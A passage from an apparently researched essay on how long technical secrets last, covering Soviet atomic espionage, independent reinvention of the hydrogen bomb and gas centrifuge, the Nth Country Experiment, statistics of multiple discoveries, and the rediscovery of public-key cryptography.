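Fuchs was by far the most valuable. His information on plutonium was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no samples to measure, and he also passed on early ideas about the hydrogen bomb. Greenglass understood much less, but a service that feared disinformation could use even a crude sketch to check what a physicist had told it. Koval could report on the factories, where the project spent most of its money and effort.

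None of the five was exposed until after the Soviet test. American codebreakers on the Venona project found evidence that led to Fuchs, whose confession led to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. Dividing knowledge into compartments protected the Soviet network better than it had protected the bomb. Hall, for example, escaped prosecution partly because he had used a different courier, so Gold could not testify against him.

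### Who stayed in the dark

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public until Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. It was also mostly hidden from Germany, the enemy that had prompted it. British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent physicist in the German project, guessed that an American dilettante had bluffed the US government. Otto Hahn said that if the Americans really had a uranium bomb, "they have been very clever in keeping it secret".

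Wellerstein warns that some of the ten said little, so the recordings do not prove that nobody in Germany knew. An informant in Switzerland had told Heisenberg about an American heavy-water plant, and in 1944 a German official asked him about a rumor that the Americans would drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. But the questions that German intelligence sent to a supposed agent in America, whom the FBI controlled, suggest that it knew very little. In early 1945 it was still asking where the Americans made heavy water. It did not ask about enriching uranium, and it seems not to have known that huge graphite reactors were already running in Washington State.

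Vannevar Bush was largely right that the project had not leaked to the enemy, but it is less clear that American security deserves the credit. German spy networks were badly compromised, and German physicists were so sure they were ahead that they had little reason to look. The Soviet Union had sympathizers inside the laboratories and the patience to use them. The same security measures that kept the secret from Germany throughout the war failed against the Soviet Union almost from the start.

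### Spies, a published report and Hiroshima

Espionage was only one of the ways the Soviet Union learned from the American bomb. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved that the weapon worked, and a few days later the United States published an official account of the project. These three sources supplied different kinds of knowledge, but their effects are difficult to separate because they arrived within a few months of each other.

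Spies gave the Soviet Union much of the central idea behind the bomb and the instructions for building it. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying some 3,000 pages of new material, and complained that Soviet work was in a completely unsatisfactory state, especially the supply of raw materials and the separation of isotopes (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). His laboratory had about 100 people that year, including support staff. In October 1945 Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

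Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where the stolen information came from. Many believed another Soviet group was working on the same problems, or that Kurchatov had wonderful scientific intuition. He and the few others who knew the source did not fully trust the material, so the Soviet scientists repeated the work. This used up some of the time the theft might have saved, though checking an answer is much quicker than finding it by trial and error.

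The official account was the Smyth Report, which Groves had commissioned from the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to explain how the project had spent so much money. It described at length the enormous effort needed to produce plutonium but left out implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb. In Bernstein's view, it mainly revealed how hard the materials were to make. The report was still useful to a rival because it showed which industrial routes had worked, and because Soviet managers could give it to any engineer without exposing a spy. A Russian translation was in print by early 1946.

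Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the MAUD report had already convinced Kurchatov of that in 1942. The bombing made Stalin willing to spend far more. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for another 400 people for the laboratory. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb a crash program, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way, about half of them finding and mining uranium. Four years of excellent intelligence had not produced a commitment anywhere near that size. Even perfect protection against spies would not have prevented this effect of Hiroshima.

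### How much time the spies saved

The best-known estimate comes from Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Wanganui Chronicle, 1950). Dean also said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs had been one of those who "knew all about it". The newspaper's summary doesn't explain how the estimate was calculated, and the estimate covers only Fuchs.

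Russian accounts of how much espionage helped have mostly depended on who was giving them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, intelligence veterans claimed that espionage had produced the bomb. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, rejected this in *The Khariton version*, written with Smirnov. Yet he also told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had chosen to copy the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, estimate that espionage saved about a year. They have an interest in crediting the physicists, but their figure is at the lower end of the range given by Dean, the American official.

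In the interview, Holloway says he thinks the Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. He gives no number for the delay. The physicists' own work supports him. By 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated that a uranium bomb would need kilograms of material instead of tons. Rudolf Peierls and another refugee physicist in Britain had made the same breakthrough the year before. Khariton and Zeldovich had started from a paper that Peierls had published in an ordinary journal.

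Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much time the spies saved, since the Soviet scientists redid the work themselves. He also argues that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, and that the spies helped much less with that. The Soviet timetable supports this argument. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947 and missed the date by two years, although he had the design. In August 1945 the government did not know where it would get its uranium. Khariton and a fellow physicist, sent to Germany in May 1945, had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there, and Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. Technical problems then closed the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

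American forecasts provide another check. In July 1948, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the agency repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Analysts repeated it again about three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced that the United States had detected the explosion. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) attributes this to the analysts' limited involvement in scientific intelligence work.

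The CIA's forecast was almost four years too late. If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, then without it they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two to three years before the CIA's date. On that estimate, espionage accounts for at most about half of the error.

Much of the rest concerned uranium. Groves had helped secure about 97 percent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would run short. But few people had ever prospected for uranium, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. The CIA had evidence of this in 1947, when a source in a German chemical plant reported monthly shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union could not have the ore for a program of that size,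 and kept their estimate. Steury adds that they made no allowance for espionage, published information or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

Soviet secrecy misled them too. A State Department note on the estimate of July 1, 1949, said there were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviet Union making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor, but Kurchatov had started up a graphite reactor in December 1946.

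Some people who ignored the classified uranium figures, or had never seen them, made better forecasts. In October 1945 Szilard told Congress that the Soviet Union might need six years. In 1946 Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who later chaired the Pentagon's task force on secrecy, said five. Both forecasts pointed to about 1951, close to when the Soviets would have tested a bomb without the spies, if Dean was right. This may have been luck, since Gordin points out that "five years" was a popular answer among people with quite different reasons, many of whom were still giving it several years later. He also thinks that Groves, who at one point said 15 to 20 years, had correctly identified the obstacles. Problems with uranium and heavy industry did slow the Soviet program the most, but Groves had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to take what the project needed from a starving country and strip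 factories from the countries he occupied.

After the war, many scientists said that the only real secret had been that the bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves and other well-informed officers saw secrecy as a way to make a rival spend more time and money. On their view, the theft did damage because the year or two it saved the Soviet Union was a large part of a four-year American monopoly. The theft also spared Soviet designers much trial and error while Stalin was demanding results, but it could not supply uranium, reactors or people who knew how to run them. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decree to its first test, while the United States, with no design to copy, had taken about three and a half.

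## Nuclear designs that other countries worked out again

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb from a stolen design, so that bomb does not show how long a capable team takes to work out a design itself. Three other cases provide better evidence: the hydrogen bomb, which five countries developed between 1951 and 1968; an American experiment in which a few young physicists designed an atomic bomb from public sources; and the gas centrifuge, a uranium-enrichment machine that some 20 countries have built. None of these is a pure case of independent invention, because the newcomers always knew at least that the device was possible, and sometimes knew much more.

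### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, which can make it far more powerful than an atomic bomb alone. From 1942 until 1950, Edward Teller pursued a design at Los Alamos that physicists later called the "classical Super", but it did not work. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an approach that worked. Four other countries later arrived at essentially the same idea.

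| Country | First atomic test | Decisive idea | First test of the idea | Reported outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Early 1951 | November 1952 | None |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Early 1954 | November 1955 | Klaus Fuchs's reports; fallout from the 1952 American test |
| Britain | October 1952 | About 1955 | 1957 | Fallout from the 1955 Soviet test |
| China | October 1964 | Autumn 1965 | June 1967 | None established |
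| France | February 1960 | April 1967 | August 1968 | A British hint in September 1967 |

The Chinese and French dates for the idea come from later accounts by people in those programs, and the British date is approximate. Leaving Britain aside, each country went from the idea to a test in less than two years. The time from the first atomic test to the idea varied much more, from about one year in China to seven in France. For a country that could already make atomic bombs, finding the right idea seems to have been the main obstacle, though governments also differed in how badly they wanted the weapon.

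The American secret lasted about three years against the Soviet Union, the United States' most important rival. It lasted more than 14 years against China and about 16 against France, partly because both countries started late.

### Where the Soviet idea came from

Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946 and left the laboratory that June, nearly five years before the breakthrough of 1951. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, concluded that Fuchs could not have told Moscow anything useful. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) helped to bring to light a secret memorandum of May 1952 in which Bethe wrote that calculations in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 program to be wrong, so anyone who followed it would have failed too. He also thought that the breakthrough had depended on a series of accidents that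 the Soviet Union was unlikely to repeat.

Teller disagreed. He pointed out that the 1946 conference, which Fuchs attended and Bethe did not, had discussed the main principle. He called his own discovery a "relatively slight modification" of ideas people already had in 1946. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes his reply beside Bethe's memorandum. The dispute was also political, because if Teller was right, the opponents of a crash program, above all Robert Oppenheimer, might have wasted an American lead.

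Soviet archives have since shown that each man was partly right. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, by Holloway, summarizes the findings of German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist who studied papers closed to foreign scholars. Fuchs did pass on the principle that worried Teller, although he told the FBI that he had not. But nobody in the Soviet program recognized its use. Yakov Zeldovich, who led the Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, apparently studied Fuchs's report in the spring of 1948 and overlooked the crucial part.

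Andrei Sakharov, a younger physicist in a separate group, might have noticed it. In January 1949 he proposed something close to half of the eventual solution. Two months later the program's scientific head asked Lavrenty Beria to let the leader of Sakharov's group see the intelligence. Beria refused because he did not want unnecessary people to see it, so the stolen American idea did not reach Sakharov, the person best prepared to use it.

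Zeldovich's group meanwhile kept working on its own version of the classical Super until about the end of 1953. The Americans had found in 1950 that the approach was hopeless, but this finding did not reach Moscow. It was probably the most valuable American secret of those years, since it could have been stated in one sentence and could have saved the Soviet group more than three years of work. Fuchs's information had, however, first aroused Soviet interest in the weapon, and his 1948 report led the government to enlarge the effort.

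Hirsch and Mathews proposed that the Soviets had learned from the debris that the American test of November 1952 scattered through the atmosphere. They argued that a good laboratory could have worked out from this debris how the bomb operated. Bethe, who had chaired the American committee that analyzed Soviet debris, told them that this was probably what had happened, though he could not prove it. He thought the three years between the American and Soviet tests were about as long as the work would have taken. Vannevar Bush, who had urged the Secretary of State to postpone the American test, later testified that the Soviets must have learned from it.

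The evidence is now stronger against the idea that Soviet scientists deduced the hydrogen bomb's design from the fallout of the 1952 American test. Carson Mark, who succeeded Bethe at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could have done so, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. Goncharov found evidence that Soviet designers had learned nothing of interest from the test. They also spent more than a year after it on the approach that did not work, which would be strange if they had learned of a better one from the fallout. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) add in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that even after the Soviet scientists had their own version, they were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle.

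By then the Soviet Union already had a different thermonuclear weapon, Sakharov's "layer cake", which it tested in August 1953. It was about 20 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. American experts have often dismissed it as not a true hydrogen bomb because, unlike the later type, it could not be scaled up to almost any size. Even so, it gave the Soviet Union a way to destroy a city without the American secret. Historians broadly accept that it was an original Soviet design, although Teller had considered a similar one in 1946. Wellerstein and Geist think that work on the layer cake also led toward the decisive idea, which first appears in the Soviet archives in a short memo of January 1954.

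Sakharov called this the "third idea", and his memoirs are oddly vague about who had it. He wrote that several people apparently thought of it at the same time, and that he was one of them. The historian Gennady Gorelik, in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, compares three explanations:

- Goncharov thought that the huge American test of March 1954 had made someone remember Fuchs's old report.
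- Thomas Reed, an American weapons designer, suspected another spy in 1954.
- Gorelik himself thinks that Sakharov worked it out, and that Zeldovich then recognized the idea he had missed in Fuchs's report and supplied details without naming the source.

Gorelik admits that no document covers the crucial months. The case for another spy rests largely on Lev Feoktistov, a member of Zeldovich's group, who thought the idea had appeared too suddenly to be homegrown and that a few words from a well-placed spy would have been enough. But Wellerstein and Geist found no evidence in the declassified records that Soviet scientists had any insight into the American design. They also point out that the security services would have had good reason to claim credit once Sakharov became a dissident, because doing so would have discredited him.

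Sakharov very probably reinvented the hydrogen bomb design that Teller and Ulam had found in 1951. But according to Gorelik, a stolen report helped Sakharov's colleagues with the details, and everyone in the Soviet program knew that the Americans had exploded an enormous device.

### Britain, China and France

Britain may have had more direct help. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had given them because it wanted their opinion. If so, the fallout explanation, which looks weak for the Soviet Union, would hold for Britain. However, Bethe was recalling the conversation almost 30 years later, and Britain would have had little time to use the idea, because the Soviet test took place in late November 1955 and Britain was testing its own designs in 1957.

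China is the best candidate for independent invention after the Soviet Union. By Chinese accounts, the physicist Yu Min and his colleagues found the idea in Shanghai in the autumn of 1965. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the speed of the Chinese program was "a puzzle to which I have no solution". His puzzlement is not evidence of a leak. A team starting in the 1960s knew that three countries had succeeded and could draw on 20 more years of published physics, advantages that Teller had lacked in the 1940s.

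France took the longest to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, eight and a half years. The Defense Science Board task force cited the British and Chinese bombs as examples of failed secrecy but did not mention the French one, which would have supported its argument less well. Pierre Billaud, a scientist in the French program, later wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol had proposed the right idea in April 1967 but the others had not taken it up. In September, by his account, William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb work, let the French military attaché in London know which approach was correct. France tested its bomb 11 months later.

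If Billaud's account is right, the French already had the secret in writing when they received the hint, just as the Soviet program had the main principle in its files from 1948. They lacked a reason to pick that idea over the others. Knowing which of several ideas works is more useful than knowing that some idea works, and almost as easy to pass on. Cook would have needed only a sentence or two, so guarding blueprints closely may not protect this kind of knowledge.

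### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, before China's first atomic test, the Livermore laboratory in California set out to test directly how much protection secrecy gave. Livermore was one of the two American centers for designing nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, analysts had started to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever came next. Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to act as that country's weapons designers. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

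The participants had to produce a credible design for a bomb big enough to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. An informal committee followed their progress and communicated with them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. They needed security clearances to read their own work, because the design would be "born classified", meaning classified from the moment they created it.

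The laboratory had expected the project to last a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design underwent what the report called a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then spent months briefing government agencies in the style of a television news program. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. A State Department notice for one of the briefings said that three young physicists, working part-time, had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design".

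The Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, according to the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that it attracted wide attention in 2003 because an official study had found, more than 30 years earlier, that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons.

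The physicists Dobson and Selden listed two advantages they had over the scientists of wartime Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb could work, and they had two decades of new publications in the relevant fields. Their result therefore shows what was left of the secret in 1964, after Hiroshima and those publications had revealed much of it, but not how long the design would have stayed secret if nobody had used the bomb. Government reviewers still withhold the list of publications that the physicists used, presumably because finding the right ones was a large part of the work.

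The participants were not typical either. James Frank, who edited the report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, since Livermore chose its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care less about interesting work and more about quick results, so the three person-years may overstate the time a design required.

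A design on paper also leaves most of the work undone. Nobody built the bomb, and the experts who judged that it would have worked had years of experience and data from real tests, which a new nuclear state would not have. The physicists thought that their atomic bomb was credible without a test but saw no way to say the same of a hydrogen bomb. The exercise assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories and factories. An appendix lists the cost of a typical plutonium production plant as $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run it, including the salaries of several hundred people. The secret design had taken three physicist-years of work. Even if secrecy had doubled or tripled that, it would have added little to the time and expense of the whole program.

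### The gas centrifuge

The centrifuge made it much easier to produce the material for a bomb. It spins uranium gas very fast to separate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction from the rest. American scientists had tried the method in the 1940s without success. After the war, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on it, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe. By 1953, they and their Soviet colleagues had developed a simple, reliable machine.

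In the summer of 1956 the Soviet Union let Zippe go. According to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, American intelligence agents intercepted him, and he was eventually persuaded to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in his chapter of Sokolski's 2014 edited volume, *Moving Beyond Pretense*, that the freed prisoners remembered the principles of the machine. In 1957 American intelligence learned about it by interviewing one of them, West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch designers learned the basic ideas from another in a long talk at a conference. The Soviet secret had lasted about four years, and it ended because the Soviet Union released people who knew it.

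Zippe arrived in Virginia in 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for his work, treated its own centrifuge research as secret but allowed his reports to become public between 1958 and 1960. Kemp says this was because officials doubted that the Soviet machine was any good and because classifying a foreigner's reports was inconvenient. In 1960 the commission changed its mind. Its chairman, John McCone, warned that the centrifuge would complicate efforts to control nuclear arms. American delegations persuaded every research program in the West to classify its work, but by then copies of the reports were all over the world.

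Centrifuge programs began in Israel, France and China by 1961, in Australia in 1965, and in Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil during the 1970s. Almost all of them started from Zippe's published reports. The teams were often very small. The early American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff, none with centrifuge experience, and each took about 15 months to perfect a machine suitable for mass production. Australia took almost six years, the longest on record, but its team started with three people and never exceeded six. The programs with known dates took 25 months on average.

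Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge designs, the most famous theft in the field, may have mattered less than these reports. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor. The Dutch had founded the enrichment company Urenco with British and German partners in 1971 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* covers its history). In 1975 Khan took designs and lists of suppliers for Pakistan, and he later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kemp argues that the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. The stolen machine was advanced and very hard to make, some of the specifications were missing, and the compromises that followed took away the performance that had made it attractive. Khan's customers had the same problems, and dealing with him exposed them to the intelligence agencies that were watching him.

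This judgment about what Pakistan could have done otherwise assumes that the country would have chosen the simpler machine and organized the work well. Khan's contribution may also have been partly political, since Kemp grants that black-market help could win a program more money and attention from its leaders. The outside help that clearly sped up the work, in Iraq and South Africa, came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan's documents.

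Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state could now make basic centrifuges without foreign help. He counts 20 countries that have acquired centrifuges, 14 of which developed machines good enough for weapons without foreign help. In the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the second figure as 13 rather than 14.

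Most of the 14 programs counted as working "without foreign assistance" already had the basic idea of the centrifuge and some of the instructions, because a country could have read the American reports and still be counted. The programs therefore show that a small team with published instructions could acquire the remaining skill in one to three years, not that 14 countries invented the centrifuge independently. They are much weaker evidence of how long the secret would have lasted if the commission had classified Zippe's work in 1958, although the other former prisoners were already talking to the Germans and the Dutch. All 20 countries in the full count succeeded, so 14 out of 20 is not a success rate. MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with Kemp, mentions Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose own institutions held them back.

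Governments hid their centrifuges well even as the knowledge of how to build them spread. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the Soviet method reached Washington that same year. But American intelligence kept reporting that the Soviet Union had no centrifuge plants, and the United States found out only some 34 years later, when Russia told it after the Soviet collapse. A rival can evidently learn a technique without knowing that the first holder is using it on a large scale.

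### Knowledge without weapons

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Kemp lists more than nine countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb. He told MIT News that most such countries seem satisfied with having the ability in case they ever need it. He attributes their restraint to trade and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and to a widespread belief that responsible states do without them. Jenkins emphasizes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. He counted only nine members that had engaged in secret nuclear activities or were suspected of it, and all but two gave up well short of a weapon.

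Sweden and Italy had much of the knowledge that technical barriers were supposed to deny them, and they stopped for reasons of their own, so the small number of nuclear powers is poor evidence that secrecy worked. Technical barriers did still stop some countries, and Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

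## How often discoveries are made twice

The Soviet, British, Chinese and French teams that worked out the hydrogen bomb knew that someone else had already built one. In other cases, which sociologists call multiples, people have made the same discovery without knowing that anyone else had. The frequency of multiples matters because independent invention can end a secret that nobody steals or leaks.

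### The lists

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had independently reached the same conclusion over the previous century and a half, and that Francis Bacon had set down some of its main elements at least 350 years earlier.

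Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, had made a stronger claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*: "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Merton thought that when only one person made a discovery, it was usually because others heard the news before they could make it themselves. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes one of his more plausible arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect someone else to get there first.

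Unpublished discoveries provide a better test, because no news of them could stop others from pursuing the same result. Henry Cavendish, a reclusive English physicist, left many results in his private papers. He had the law of electric force by about 1773, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. Cavendish also found Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it. Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the mid-1660s and told few people. Gottfried Leibniz had his own version about ten years later. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), the modern consensus is that the two worked independently.

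Such examples prove that rediscovery can happen, but Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* argues that they cannot show how common it is, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. Merton also conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians can identify the scientists who solved a problem but usually not those who tried and failed, so nobody knows how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time.

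### Price's apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1963 that chance alone could produce the multiples on these lists. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching at random for one apple. Some men grab the same apple, so some apples are left on the tree.

The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events, gives the results. If people make each potential discovery μ times on average during some period, the share that they make exactly k times is

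P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With 1,000 men and 1,000 apples, μ is 1. About 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, and 80 have three or more. Multiples make up 42% of the apples picked, but 37% of all the apples remain on the tree. If discovery works this way, a long list of multiples can coexist with a large number of discoveries that nobody makes in the period.

According to his *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Simonton found in 1978 that the Poisson formula predicted nearly all the variation in the lists of multiple discoveries compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that many potential discoveries fail completely and that the lists miss many multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. In 1979, he compared three explanations of multiples, using 579 cases and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support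 for chance, less for the spirit of the times and the least for individual genius.

Nobody can list the discoveries that no one has made, so their number is an inference. The lists also leave out discoveries made only once, so anyone fitting the formula has to estimate μ from the relative numbers of doubles, triples and so on. Merton's list of 264 multiples had 179 doubles and 51 triples. Under the formula, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, which makes μ about 0.85 and leaves 43% of potential discoveries unmade. But comparing triples with the 17 quadruples gives a μ of 1.3, and comparing quadruples with the six quintuples gives 1.8. If the formula were right, the three estimates would differ only by random error.

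Merton's list contains more discoveries with many independent finders than the Poisson formula predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found this long tail in Merton's list, in Simonton's later collection of 1,434 multiples, and in two modern data sets. The formula still fits most cases because most multiples have only two finders.

A likely reason is that some discoveries attract far more effort than others. Suppose people make half of all potential discoveries 0.2 times on average and the other half 1.8 times. The overall average is still 1, but 49% go unmade instead of 37%. The unmade share is 17% in the popular half and 82% in the unpopular half. Most secrets worth guarding for decades probably belong to the popular half, so an average over all discoveries would make them look safer than they are.

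The same reasoning applies to one discovery over time. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, treats proofs of a single theorem as random arrivals, starting when someone first thinks of the conjecture. The model applies only if researchers work in isolation, as mathematicians on opposite sides in the Cold War roughly did. If proofs arrive at a steady rate of r per year, the chance that none arrives in t years is exp(−rt). This is the survival model with independent invention as the only risk.

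### Are the twins identical?

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford, extends Merton's claim to technology. Drawing on surveys of hundreds of important inventions, he argues that two or more teams made almost every one at nearly the same time. If so, he says, the patent office should refuse patents on most major inventions, since others would have produced them anyway.

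His critics replied in IPWatchdog (2011) that he had neglected crucial facts in his sources. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects that he tacitly assumed the "simultaneous" inventors had the same invention. The light bulb illustrates the problem. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in America both made working carbon lamps around 1879, but Swan's early lamps had thick, low-resistance rods that drew heavy currents, while Edison's thin, high-resistance filament made it affordable to light a whole district from one power station.

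Scientific discoveries counted as the same can also differ. In 1874 Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Achille Le Bel separately explained why some molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Van 't Hoff pictured a carbon atom with four bonds pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron, while Le Bel argued from symmetry and did not commit himself to that shape. According to Brooke, one philosopher nonetheless cited the case as evidence that an idea becomes irresistible once scientists have enough data.

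Computer searches for twin discoveries have similar trouble. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) looked for papers that later research used in nearly the same way. They also examined the ten papers for which their measure of how far a paper breaks with earlier work differed most from the standard one. All ten belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, but their definition also includes a single team that splits its result between two papers. Li and colleagues looked for papers that displaced the same earlier work and concluded that breakthroughs generally come in multiples. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data, so the two papers were not independent in the sense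 that matters for secrecy.

These objections matter most when an invention's value lies in its details, because the lists then overstate how quickly others catch up. For a rival who wants any lamp that works, Swan's counts as a rediscovery, and the lists are roughly right.

### Rates from fuller counts

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, found 10,927 pairs of twin papers in PubMed, a database of medical and biological research. He looked for papers that other scientists repeatedly cited in the same parentheses, as if for a single finding. On INSEAD Knowledge, he acknowledges that some of the twins are "more identical than others". Although his method is good for finding twins, it gives a poor estimate of how common they are because it can recognize only papers that others have cited often enough.

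To estimate how often discoveries are made twice, Clancy looked for data that also cover discoveries made only once. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic scientists whether anyone had beaten them to a result. About 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got a similar figure, 2.9%, for protein structures between 1999 and 2017. Their data are unusually complete because biologists confidentially deposit nearly every structure in a central database before publishing, so the data include projects that scientists might otherwise have dropped without telling anyone after being beaten.

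Patents seem to give a far lower rate. Until 2013 the US patent office held formal contests when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of them between 1998 and 2014, when inventors filed millions of successful applications, so only about 0.02% faced a contest. But this count includes only cases where two parties filed for essentially the same thing at about the same time, and it misses anyone who heard of the rival and gave up. Clancy also estimated that later applicants reinvented something already patented at a rate of no more than about 8% per decade. He puts little weight on this figure because some of those applicants may have been copying.

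If the risk of rediscovery stays at 2% to 3% a year, an unpublished discovery has a 54% to 67% chance of going 20 years without being found again. But Clancy found that important work attracts more rivals. In the protein data, the most popular group of related structures had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Structures that two teams solved independently received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. As an illustration, he suggests a rate of 10% a year for important ideas, which would leave a 12% chance of no rediscovery in 20 years.

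Clancy concludes that the main body of knowledge does not depend on any one discoverer, but its minor offshoots can. The discoveries most likely to be lost with their discoverer are those whose importance nobody could see in advance. By the same logic, they would stay secret longest, though their holders might not think them worth guarding.

### When the first finder kept quiet

People stop looking for a result once it is published, which makes rediscovery look rare, but they have no such reason to stop when the result is secret. Cryptography has the best-documented cases of rediscovery because intelligence agencies and academics worked on the same problems, and some agencies later revealed when they had made their discoveries.

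In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard from a colleague about James Ellis's 1970 proposal for public-key cryptography and found a working method in an evening. The receiver multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Each picks a secret number, puts it through a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, and sends the answer. Each then combines the other's answer with their own secret number, which gives both the same key.

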